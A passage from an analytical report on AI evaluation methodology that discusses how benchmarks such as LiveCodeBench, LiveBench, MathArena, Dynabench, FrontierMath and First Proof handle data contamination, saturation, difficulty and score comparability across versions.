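The most serious objection is that a single number cannot describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues assume that it can for simplicity, and they acknowledge that this is false. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, than its capability value predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data which found that two numbers explained most of the variation. One was close to general capability, and the other distinguished models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

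The assumption still works fairly well for broad comparisons. Across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81 per cent of the variation on average. But the models ranged from very weak to very strong, and nearly any test would separate those extremes. Among leading models with similar overall ability, differences in specialisation matter more.

Epoch AI partly addresses this with separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these indices keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but recalculate each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its overall score suggests. But the method forces every field to improve at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can't show whether mathematics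 has advanced faster than software engineering.

The size of the units is also partly a choice. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula makes these two steps equal, but no experiment has shown that they are equal in any other sense. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who made the first intelligence tests, had the same difficulty. Moses quotes their admission that their scale only ranked people, though they thought it was "equivalent to a measure" for practical purposes.

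Kolen distinguishes equating from other ways of putting scores on one scale. Equating corrects for differences in difficulty between tests with the same kind of content, which makes their scores interchangeable. Tests with different content can share a scale, but their scores are not interchangeable. AIMEs from two different years could be equated, at least for models in the middle of the range. No statistical method could make FrontierMath and WinoGrande scores interchangeable, because the two tests differ in content.

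### How MathArena fills in missing results

*MathArena* stops testing older models and adds new benchmarks, so its results table has many gaps. A plain average would favour models that took the easier tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a solution inspired by the ECI but applied to single questions. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty and a slope. The team chooses the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable, then uses them to calculate every model's chance of solving every question, including those it never attempted. A model's expected performance is its average chance across all the questions.

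This gives the team a single measure of progress that continued after the AIME had saturated. The best model's average was 45 per cent in May 2025 (o4-mini) and 84 per cent a year later (GPT-5.5). Most of the benchmarks behind the second figure are newer than o4-mini, so comparing the two models fairly requires retesting o4-mini or estimating how it would have scored.

The team ran two checks on the method. Giving all questions the same slope, as in the Rasch formula, left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.99. When the team removed one family of benchmarks at a time, nine of the top ten models always stayed in the top ten, but one of them moved by as many as five places. The ranking near the top therefore depends partly on which benchmarks the team includes. Both checks concern the ranking, and neither tests how accurately the method can recover known results that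 are hidden from it.

*Beyond Benchmarks* also contains evidence against using a single ability value. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat GPT-5.4 by 85.8 to 82.3 per cent on final-answer contests, but lost by 16.2 to 37.7 on BrokenArXiv, which tests whether models resist "proving" false statements. If each model has only one ability value, the model with the higher value should do better on both. The method can't reproduce this reversal, so its estimate for a missing result may be far off when a model has unusual strengths.

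A public dataset of results from Balunovic and colleagues covers 1,734 items and 104 models, so other researchers can test alternatives. If enough of these models took at least two years' AIME exams before they could have trained on the questions, the data could directly link those exams.

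## How do other refreshed benchmarks get and replace their problems?

Evaluators who use the AIME get thirty problems from the MAA once a year, at a difficulty that suits students. Developers who refresh their own benchmarks make these choices themselves. Some collect problems from contests held throughout the year, and some replace part of their test on a schedule. Others ask people to write questions that current models get wrong, produce variants of old problems, or turn new research papers into questions. All these methods can supply problems that a model has not seen, but they differ in how much work they take, whether the test gets harder as models improve, and whether scores on one version can be compared with scores on the next.

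### Dated streams of contest problems

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects 511 programming problems that the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces published between May 2023 and May 2024. Each problem carries the date of its contest, and evaluators score a model only on problems within a chosen window of dates. For a model with a training cutoff at the end of October 2023, the window starts in November. If the developer has not published a cutoff, evaluators use the model's release date instead. The model writes a program for each problem, which counts as correct only if it passes all of that problem's tests (17 on average).

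The dates also help reveal contamination. If a model has trained on the older problems, its accuracy should fall on problems from around its training cutoff. On LeetCode problems, a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model's accuracy fell from about 60 per cent on those from May 2023 to about zero on those from September, when DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, and OpenAI gives that month as the model's cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5 per cent on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3 per cent on later ones.

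This is better evidence than a comparison of two AIME papers, because the models answered the same problems and their scores fell at different dates. A hard batch of problems would have lowered every model's score in the same month, but GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change. The websites also rated a similar share of problems as hard before September 2023 (22 per cent) and since (25 per cent).

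The sizes of the drops are less certain. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, which gives a standard error of about 12 points for a model that solves half of them. The DeepSeek model averaged about 16 per cent on problems from all three websites since September, so its score of zero in September probably overstates the lasting drop. If Codestral's two scores also cover all three websites, the gap between them is slightly under two standard errors, so chance could explain it.

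The drops appeared mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady. Jain and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that more LeetCode solutions circulate online, just as training data may contain more copies of AIME problems than of HMMT problems because the AIME is better known.

Scoring a model only on problems from a chosen window makes the result less precise, because fewer problems remain. For a model that solves half of all 511 problems, the standard error is about 2.2 points. A model with a cutoff at the end of February 2024 would have only about 120 clean problems, and the standard error would double. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator has to use a window that is clean for both. After seeing DeepSeek's results, Jain and colleagues therefore scored every model on the 349 problems released since September 2023.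 Published scores from different windows are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of problems, but anyone can rerun a model on another window.

Jain and colleagues chose problems whose difficulty suited the models of 2024. Those models scored close to zero on most contest problems, which made the models hard to compare, so the team left out AtCoder's advanced contests and any problem above a fixed rating. This filter kept the test informative at the time, but if the maintainers never relax it, new problems will stay at the 2024 level as models improve. The websites also publish harder problems, so the maintainers could raise the difficulty without writing problems themselves.

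A benchmark that uses dated problems also needs someone to keep collecting new ones. According to systems-analysis.ru, the sixth release was still the latest public set of LiveCodeBench's program-writing problems on 10 July 2026. If a model's training cutoff is later than the last problem in that release, the set has no problems published after the cutoff to test it on, however many contests the websites have held since.

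MathArena's team runs a similar benchmark in mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes how the team adds the latest Project Euler problem every week, or about fifty a year. Project Euler keeps its answers secret, so the team checks the models' answers by submitting them to the website. By May 2026 the team had the correct answer to every problem in the benchmark, but the website's terms forbid publishing the answers.

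Running the stream for longer than a few months exposed a problem with the test conditions. Models may run code while they work on a Project Euler problem, and in September 2025 the team allowed 20 runs per problem, which was more than any model then needed. A few months later a user reported that the test was probably understating what some downloadable models could do, and the team found that these models often came close to the limit. When it raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 25 to 50 per cent. Comparing scores from before and after the change would therefore make the effect of the higher limit look like a large gain in ability.

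### Replacing a sixth of the test at a time

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of about 1,000 questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Many questions draw on recent material. In one task, a program inserts spelling mistakes into the abstract of a new research paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. The mathematics questions include problems from the 2023 AMC 12 and the 2024 AIME, with altered wording and reordered answer options.

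The maintainers plan to replace one sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole test changes about every six months. They hold back each new batch for a month, which keeps a sixth of the test private at any time. They give priority to replacing the oldest tasks and those that are easiest for current models. Removing easy tasks keeps the test difficult, but if the maintainers replace an easy task before an older one, some hard questions will stay public for longer than six months. Memorised answers to those questions would add most to a strong model's score.

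Every update also requires testing the models again. White and colleagues limit the leaderboard to 40 to 50 models, usually about two versions from each model family. With about 200 questions a month, the models produce up to about 10,000 answers. Writing the questions takes less work, since programs can produce many of them from fresh material.

The maintainers fell behind this schedule in the first year. White and colleagues first published their paper in June 2024, and a later version includes results for a GPT-4o model dated 20 November. By then they had completed two updates instead of about five. The first added 90 questions and, by their description, replaced none. The second replaced 132 questions, or 13 per cent of the test.

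It is unclear whether LiveBench has since kept to its schedule of replacing a sixth of the test each month. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of record scores, repeats that schedule but does not check the dates of the updates. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page mentions only "periodic releases". The maintainers have added to the test, however, since *Position* counts 21 sets of questions in seven categories, up from 18 in six.

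The updates made the test slightly harder. Among models that took every version, average scores fell by about 1.2 per cent between the original questions and the second update. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive versions, but most of the questions also stayed the same.

Retiring easy questions keeps a benchmark difficult only if the replacements get harder as quickly as models improve, and these did not. White and colleagues aimed for the top models to solve 30 to 70 per cent of each task, and the best model in their paper, o1-preview, averaged 64.7 per cent. By the time of Akhtar and colleagues' study, the top models had reached around 79 per cent.

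### Questions written to defeat a model

On the platform Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues ask annotators to write examples that a target model gets wrong but another person gets right. Suppose the model has to label film reviews as positive or negative. An annotator might try "I expected to leave after ten minutes and stayed for the credits", which a person easily recognises as praise. If the model labels it negative and a second person labels it positive, the sentence goes into the test.

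This method ties the test's difficulty to the models. When a better model becomes the target, the old tricks stop working and annotators have to find new ones. Requiring a second person to answer correctly also removes many questions that the model missed only because they were faulty. Such questions can be common. When MathArena's team looked for contest problems that the best models could not solve, half the candidates on one late list were faulty.

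The main objection to selecting questions that a model fails is that they reflect the weaknesses of that model, or of its generation. Suppose models A and B each fail 20 per cent of 1,000 questions, their failures are unrelated, and an evaluator keeps only the 200 questions that A fails. A then scores zero on the new test and B scores 80 per cent, although they are equally good. Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion is usually smaller, but the model used to select the questions is always at a disadvantage. A later generation may also have lost those weaknesses, and the questions will then be no harder for it than ordinary ones.

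In 2023, two years after Dynabench launched, Contextual AI wrote that the platform's adversarial datasets remained "far from solved". This suggests that the questions had exposed more than the quirks of 2021 models. But the post's first author, Kiela, also led Dynabench, and models have improved greatly since then.

The method also takes more work as models improve. Collecting 200 questions takes about 1,000 attempts if annotators write one that the model gets wrong every five tries, and about 10,000 if they manage it every fifty. At some point the annotators may also have to be experts, because ordinary readers will no longer be able to think of questions that the model gets wrong.

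### Templates and tests generated on demand

Programs can produce new problems much more cheaply than people. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turns grade-school word problems into templates, in which a program replaces the names and numbers with random ones. The polynomial problem from the 2022 AIME shows how this works. If the two graphs pass through the points (*a*, *p*) and (*b*, *q*), the answer is

P(0) + Q(0) = 2(*bp* − *aq*) / (*b* − *a*)

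The original points, (16, 54) and (20, 53), give 116. The points (10, 40) and (15, 38) give 88, and a program can produce thousands of other versions, each with its answer. The template needs rules about which numbers to use. For example, changing the 20 in the original to 19 gives 118⅔, which is not a valid AIME answer.

Memorising the answer "116" doesn't help a model on the new versions, but a model that has learned to add the two polynomials first can solve all of them, whether it worked out that idea or remembered it from a published solution. Balunovic and colleagues object to this kind of variation because the pattern of reasoning stays the same. White and colleagues similarly say that the problems in a version of the MATH dataset with changed numbers still closely resemble what models have trained on, and that the test never becomes harder.

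Templates are still useful for detecting memorised answers, because a model that solves the original problem but fails most of its variants probably did not solve the original by reasoning. Templates are much less useful for measuring how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

*Static Benchmarks Are Broken* (Rossiello and Subramaniam, 2026) goes further, arguing that evaluators should generate a new test each time they evaluate a model, so that no model can have seen the questions. The paper's evidence is that reordering the answer options, rewording the questions or adding irrelevant details sharply lowers scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Rossiello and Subramaniam consider this fragility unavoidable when questions are fixed and developers train on much of the web, but they think researchers can solve the problems that generated tests still have.

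Generating fresh questions prevents models from memorising particular ones, but how much that matters depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues wrote a new counterpart to GSM8K, the leading models of mid-2024 did about as well on it as on the original. Fresh questions also don't stop developers from training on the type of task, and a public generator gives them an endless supply of practice questions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) mention this risk in their survey of refreshed tests, *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*. Calling the remaining weaknesses solvable therefore seems too optimistic, at least where the generator is public and its questions are all alike.

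Some generators can make harder questions as well as new ones. The survey describes DyVal, which builds a random network of calculations, translates it into words and asks for the final value. Adding steps to the network makes the problem harder. LiveBench's logic puzzles work similarly. One has three people in a line, each with a food, a nationality and a hobby, and clues such as "the person that likes garlic is on the far left". A program can add people or attributes when the puzzles become too easy for models. However, the harder versions may mainly test whether a model can keep track of more steps, which is only one of the things that make an AIME problem difficult.

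### Questions from new research papers

Mathematicians publish thousands of papers each month, and each new theorem is a possible question. MathArena's team uses these papers for two tests that it updates monthly. In ArXivMath, the model must give a result from a recent paper, such as a number or a formula. In BrokenArXiv, the team gives the model a false statement and asks it for a proof.

For ArXivMath, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reads the abstracts of the previous month's papers and drafts a question wherever an abstract contains a result with one clear answer. It uses only abstracts so that the questions concern a paper's main results. This produces about 200 drafts a month.

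The same model then checks the drafts. It discards any question that makes sense only alongside the paper, and any whose answer a reader could guess from earlier work. It reads the full paper to add conditions that the abstract left out. It also searches the web to confirm that the paper's authors have published in the field before, since papers by non-experts are more likely to contain errors. The benchmark also excludes papers that mention using AI in the research, which will leave fewer papers to draw on if AI becomes a common tool in mathematics.

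Finally, a team member reviews the remaining questions, using the paper and the results of the automatic checks, and removes any that are doubtful. The team looks at the questions again after testing, because a model's answer sometimes reveals an ambiguity that everyone had missed. Only about 30 of the 200 drafts are kept. The human review seems necessary, because when a model wrote questions about recent texts for an earlier test called LatestEval, people who checked them found faults in about 10 per cent, according to Chen and colleagues.

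BrokenArXiv starts from about 300 drafts a month. Gemini takes a true statement from an abstract and changes it into a plausible statement that contradicts it, for example by reversing an implication. The tested model receives the instruction "Try to prove the following statement". It earns full marks for recognising that the statement is false or admitting that it cannot find a proof, half marks for proving a corrected version without saying so, and nothing for "proving" the statement as given. An AI judge grades the answers. This is fairly easy because any proof of a false statement must be wrong, so the judge only has to decide whether the model claimed to have one.

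*Beyond Benchmarks* reports these results for the questions collected up to April 2026, 103 for ArXivMath and 87 for BrokenArXiv:

| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 45.0% | 9.2% |

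Both tests separated these models much better than the AIME, on which GPT-5.5 scored 97 per cent at the time. Gemini might have had an advantage on ArXivMath because it drafted and filtered the questions, but both GPT models scored at least as high. With 103 questions, the standard error of a score near 70 per cent is about 4.5 points, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. A score from a single month's 30 questions would be no more precise than a score from one year's AIME.

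The low scores on BrokenArXiv depend heavily on the wording of the instruction. In an experiment on the 56 questions from March, the team asked models whether a statement was true or false. Gemini rejected 60.7 per cent of the false statements, but scored 13.8 per cent on the same set when told to prove them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because guessing would have earned 50 per cent on the true-or-false version. Still, the gap suggests that Gemini often goes along with a request to prove something that it would have doubted if asked. The team acknowledges that the test measures how models respond to flawed requests more than how reliable they are in research generally. A low score therefore does not show that a model is bad at mathematics.

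New papers protect against memorised answers only while they are new and models cannot look them up. The team therefore does not let models search the web on these two tests, although a mathematician using AI would normally allow it. The team also relies on the papers being correct, because an error in a theorem would become an error in the answer key.

Cost limits how often the team can update such a test. The team's third research benchmark, ArXivLean, requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-5.4 cost nearly $10 per answer on the first version, so the team updates this test every three months instead of every month.

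### What makes a refreshed test good?

Chen and colleagues found no agreed standard for judging refreshed tests, so they proposed six criteria. The AIME meets most of them fairly well:

| Criterion | Question | The AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the answers in the key right? | Editorial boards vet every problem |
| Scalability | How many new items does a given cost buy? | Free for evaluators, but only thirty a year |
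| Collision | How much do different versions overlap? | No repeated problems |
| Stable complexity | Does difficulty stay the same from version to version? | Only roughly; student averages have ranged from 4.3 to 6.6 out of 15 |
| Diversity | How much do items differ from old ones and from each other? | Varied, though some have close relatives online |
| Interpretability | Can people follow how the items came about? | People write them |

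Chen and colleagues also give formulas for most of the criteria. The collision rate, for example, is the average share of items that two versions have in common. It is zero for two AIME papers. It would be five sixths for two successive versions of LiveBench if the maintainers kept to their schedule, and zero for versions six updates apart if each update replaced the oldest questions. Complexity is harder to measure because its formula uses the variance in difficulty between versions, and they acknowledge that no measure of difficulty works for every kind of task.

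The six criteria are useful for judging protection against contamination, which is the survey's subject, but they are a poor guide to saturation. An exam could meet all six and still be useless for comparing the best models, because none of them covers whether the test can distinguish between those models. Chen and colleagues have a good reason to include stable complexity, since a drop in scores on new items could otherwise mean either contamination or greater difficulty. But a test has to become harder to keep up with improving models, and this criterion counts against a test that does so on purpose.

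### Which designs make the test harder?

The designs deal with this conflict in different ways:

| Design | Pace of replacement | Does difficulty rise as models improve? | Main cost | Comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated contest problems (LiveCodeBench, Project Euler) | As contests and new problems appear | No, unless maintainers choose harder problems | Collecting problems and checking answers | Rerun models on the same window |
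| Scheduled replacement (LiveBench) | One sixth a month, as planned | Partly, by retiring the easiest tasks | Retesting up to 50 models | Reliable only within a release |
| Questions that defeat a model (Dynabench) | Whenever annotators find new failures | Yes | Human writers, more as models improve | Difficult, because each set depends on its target |
| Templates (GSM-Symbolic) | On demand | No, unless the generator has a difficulty setting | Writing the templates | Easy, because the templates stay the same |
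| New research (ArXivMath, BrokenArXiv) | Monthly | Not automatically | Human review and running the models | Needs models that took both versions |

Only Dynabench's questions get harder as a direct result of models improving. LiveBench gets harder when its maintainers notice that a task has become easy and find a harder one. ArXivMath draws on research papers, which start at a much higher level than school contests and so leave models more room to improve, but new theorems will not be harder just because models have improved. When models can answer most questions of this kind, the team will have to change how it selects them. Contest streams and simple templates mostly replace questions with others of similar difficulty, as the AIME does.

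When a test gets harder, its scores become more difficult to compare across years. If LiveBench's leader scores 65 per cent two years in a row, the models may have improved as much as the questions got harder, or neither may have changed. White and colleagues could measure the 1.2 per cent drop only because some models had taken every version of the test. The same kind of overlap would make AIME scores from different years comparable. They keep only about two versions of each model family on the LiveBench leaderboard, which saves computing time but removes the older models that could provide this overlap. Keeping five or ten of those models would add at most 2,000 answers a month.

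## When should a test be refreshed, made harder or retired?

Making a test harder keeps it useful for testing the best models but makes new scores harder to compare with earlier ones, so its maintainers have to judge when the change is worth making. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that developers write procedures for revising, expanding or retiring a benchmark while designing it, and follow them once the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable.

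An advance rule makes it harder to keep a flattering test alive or to drop an embarrassing one. But a tie between the leading models is too crude a trigger on its own. On sixty AIME problems, the saturation index would have been "very high" even if the best model had scored only 77 per cent. The right response also depends on why the models are tied:

| Why the leading models are tied | Evidence for it | Response |
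|---|---|---|
| They remember the answers | Scores fall on new problems of equal difficulty | Refresh the test |
| The problems are too easy | Scores stay near 100 per cent on new problems | Make it harder |
| There are too few problems | Models tie at any level of score | Add problems |
| Faulty problems hold scores down | Experts find errors in the problems that models miss | Repair or retire it |
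| The problems are too hard for current models | The missed problems turn out to be sound | Keep it and wait |

*Beyond Benchmarks* argues for maintaining a collection of tests, which it calls an evaluation platform. The maintainers regularly run new models, publish the results and the models' answers, add tests as models improve, and drop tests that are no longer informative. They should also have no stake in the results. Retiring one test then does little damage, because others remain. But a platform needs a permanent team, and that team's choice of tests affects which models look best. Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek have all cited MathArena in their release materials, so they already rely to some extent on the one academic group that maintains it.

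In a podcast from Epoch AI, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who develop benchmarks there, are less worried about saturation. Burnham argues that even a test that models pass on its release day is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He suggests building small tests quickly. A team can publish a few of its harder problems as a trial, and move on to another project if models solve them.

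Ten problems are enough for such a trial. If a model solves all ten, the Wilson interval puts its accuracy on similar problems above 72 per cent, and if it solves none, below 28 per cent. From either result, the team can judge whether the full test would have room for improvement, but ten problems are too few to rank models of similar ability. Slower, more expensive work can also be worthwhile. Burnham's example is GPQA, a set of expert-checked graduate science questions released in late 2023, which in his view did not saturate until two years later.

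### Choosing problems that models fail

The most direct way to make a test harder is to keep only the problems that models get wrong. In August 2025, MathArena's team tested leading models on problems from that year's major high-school contests and made a new test, Apex, from twelve that none of them solved. By May 2026, the best score on Apex was about 80 per cent, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*.

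Building a test from problems that a model failed exaggerates later gains, such as a rise from zero to 80 per cent, in two ways. First, some of the failures are bad luck. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of 100 hard problems. It tries each one once and fails 70, which become the new test. Its recorded score on that test is zero, but on a second attempt it would solve about 21 of the 70, or 30 per cent, without having improved. A better model with a 50 per cent chance on each problem would seem to have gained about 50 points, when the real difference is 20.

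Requiring more failures reduces this effect. If four equally good models each make four independent attempts at one of these problems, the chance that all sixteen attempts fail is about 1 in 300. The problems that remain are mostly ones the models had almost no chance of solving. Apex includes only problems that several models failed, so luck probably explains only a small part of the 80 points.

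The second exaggeration comes from leaving out everything the older models could already do. Suppose the twelve problems came from a pool of 240, and the models of August 2025 solved only the other 228. They would score 95 per cent on the whole pool. A new model that also solved 80 per cent of the twelve would score 99 per cent. It would gain 4 points on the pool but 80 on Apex. The gain on Apex shows whether models have overcome a particular set of failures, but not how much better they have become at contest mathematics.

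Apex has other weaknesses as a measure of progress. Its problems have been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. It also has only twelve problems, so the standard 95 per cent confidence interval around a score of 80 per cent from a single run is plus or minus 23 points.

Humanity's Last Exam used the same kind of selection. The contributor cesaregardito explains in *Humanity's last exam* that the submission process included checking models' attempts, and that the models of October 2024 had failed the accepted questions. DeepSeek-R1 came out later and also scored poorly at first, which suggests that the questions were hard for more than the models used to choose them.

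### From final answers to proofs

Asking for proofs also makes a mathematics test harder, because a model can no longer earn full marks by guessing a pattern that gives the right number. The best model released before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5 per cent on it, or about 2 points out of 42. On the 2026 paper, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 per cent, or about 41 points. GPT-5.5 came out after the 2026 exam, so contamination is possible. A difference in difficulty between the papers is very unlikely to explain a gap of 93 percentage points. Moving from the AIME to the USAMO, the next exam in the series, therefore gave evaluators about one more year before a model came close to full marks.

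It also made grading much harder. *Beyond Benchmarks* compares the marks that three AI judges gave to 2026 USAMO proofs with the final marks after human review. As a judge, GPT-5.4 was within one percentage point of the reviewed score for all three models compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1 per cent, when the reviewed score was 47.0. An evaluator who relied on Gemini alone would have overstated that score by more than most differences between leading models. The team checked every solution by hand, and warns that such small tests can track the field's progress but cannot reliably rank models.

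A small test can also have gaps in difficulty, even if its problems are new every year. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that those five were rated 5 to 25 on Evan Chen's difficulty scale, while the sixth was rated 50. Earlier systems had already solved problems rated 30 and 40. Because the contest had no problems between 25 and 50, it could not show whether the new models had passed the level of those earlier systems.

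A year later, AI systems had reached the maximum score on the olympiad too. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to the Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026). It adds that an investor informally tested four other AI systems on the problems and reported 42 points for each. Only 7 of the 666 students had perfect scores, so the olympiad still works well as a contest for students.

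### Changing the kind of task

Test makers can also replace tasks that developers have learned to train for. The ARC Prize Foundation did this with ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026. Earlier versions showed models a few solved puzzles, whereas the new one puts them in small interactive environments where they must work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all the environments, but leading models scored under 1 per cent.

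By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup. Models had closed most of the gap to a perfect score in eight months, whereas scores on the first ARC-AGI had stayed low for about five years. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent. Whether ARC-AGI-3 counts as saturated therefore depends on how much help from the setup the evaluator allows, and any rule for retiring a test should specify this.

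Adamczewski looks for tasks whose difficulty developers can keep raising. In MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, a model receives a program's documentation and a working copy without the source code, and has to rebuild the program. The originals can range from about ten lines of code to tens of millions. The developers can therefore add larger programs when models finish the smaller ones, and program size gives them a rough common scale.

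Even so, models had solved many of the early tasks before the test came out. Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that models could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, a job he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks. They could not yet finish the hardest tasks, of around 100,000 lines, but he suspected they might with a larger budget. Adding larger programs is easier than inventing a new test, but it helps only as long as size makes the task difficult.

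### Private tests written by experts

The hard questions in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam cost more to produce because experts were paid or rewarded for writing them. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reports that none of the first six models solved more than 2 per cent of FrontierMath. The researchers warned that, at such low scores, a single correct answer could change the ranking. By 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had passed 50 per cent on FrontierMath's easier tiers.

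Whether a test like this is worth the money depends on what people would know without it. Adamczewski argues that as AI becomes more powerful, the benefit of knowing what it can do may rise along with the cost of finding out. Burnham suggests comparing benchmark budgets with AI companies' revenue, next to which even a test costing millions of dollars looks cheap. That comparison is less helpful to academic groups, which don't receive any of that revenue.

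Another problem with private tests, according to Balunovic and colleagues, is that some organisations may see them while others cannot. OpenAI, for example, commissioned most of the original FrontierMath problems and had access to many of them. Even if a developer with access doesn't train on the problems, knowing their style and subjects would help it choose similar training material. Outsiders cannot measure how much of an advantage this gives.

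They also cannot rerun the test or catch errors like FrontierMath's. There is little evidence that privacy delays saturation, but privacy makes a test easier to fix because corrected problems can stay out of training data.

### First Proof: secret until the test

The First Proof project keeps its problems secret only until it has tested the models, and then publishes everything. Mathematicians contribute results they have proved in their own research but not yet published. The organisers' first report, *First Proof* (2026), says that ten questions are too few to count as a benchmark. Anyone could try the problems in the first round, in February 2026, and the organisers did not check how much people had helped the models. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts for the company to present.

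The second round was much stricter. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. They accepted only publicly available models, or programs built on them. Thirty mathematicians then reviewed the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written them. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems.

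*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that no single system necessarily solved all seven. The best system, ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, has several AI models check and improve one another's work. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives its score as six. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives it as six or seven, because some proofs were on the border between minor and major revisions.

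First Proof also chose its problems partly because models had failed to solve them. Before the test, the contributors tried the problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the final ten. Several of the systems tested a few weeks later used models from the same families. Much of the increase from zero to seven solved problems therefore probably came from longer runs, repeated checking and the stronger Pro version of GPT-5.5, rather than from a new generation of models.

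The reviewers found things that a final-answer test would have missed. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof of a similar result, and some copied its wording without citing it. One solution to problem 5 used a new approach that impressed the reviewers. No system made substantial progress on problem 4.

The third round followed in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces its results:

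| | Second batch, June 2026 | Third batch, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 or 7 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |
| OpenAI's model | 4 or 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Lowest-scoring system | Princeton's Momus | Humanize, 0 |
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Incorrect proof | Rejected or sent for major revision | Can lose points |

The higher scores fit other evidence of progress, but they are weak evidence by themselves. An increase from six to nine on two different sets of ten problems is only about 1.6 standard errors, even if the sets are equally hard. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed.

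The new scoring penalises systems for wasting reviewers' time. An incorrect proof can receive a negative score, while a blank answer receives zero. If an incorrect proof lost a full point, a system should submit a proof only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. One system, Siege, left five problems blank and solved three of the other five.

Expert review limits how often First Proof can run. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading AI proofs is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Every round also needs new problems and more reviewers.

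Yang and colleagues avoid this bottleneck by using AI judges. Their test, TCSAlgBench, takes 398 theorems from papers accepted at two 2026 computer science conferences, and they can generate new batches from later papers. Given five runs at each theorem, the best system produced at least one proof that the judges accepted for 25.4 per cent of the theorems. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the result depends on the judges' accuracy. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found all of them correct, but with so small a sample, more than a quarter of accepted proofs could still be wrong. The check also didn't cover rejected proofs, so we can't tell from it how many correct ones the judges rejected.

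### Problems nobody has solved

Tests made of unsolved problems have no answers that could leak into training data. Epoch AI built one because reports of AI solving open problems were hard to put in context, according to its *FrontierMath* page on the project. Epoch AI writes in *About FrontierMath* that the test can serve as a "denominator". When a company announces that its model has solved three open problems, readers rarely know how many it tried. A fixed list also shows which problems the model failed to solve. Each problem comes with a program that can check a proposed solution, so expert graders aren't needed, but this requirement limits the choice of problems.

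*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) applies the idea to 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them with one attempt at each. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, it resolved three more. It solved one of the five in all four attempts, but two others in only one of three attempts each. Those two successful runs cost $363 and $617. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed.

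These results are valuable as mathematics, regardless of how well they measure the model's ability. As a benchmark score, two out of 68 has the same weakness as a score near the ceiling, because there are too few problems on which models could differ. A second model that solved the same two problems and three more would not be significantly better, since a paired test requires a lead of at least six problems for significance. Each solved problem also stops being a fair test of later models, because they can learn the published proof.

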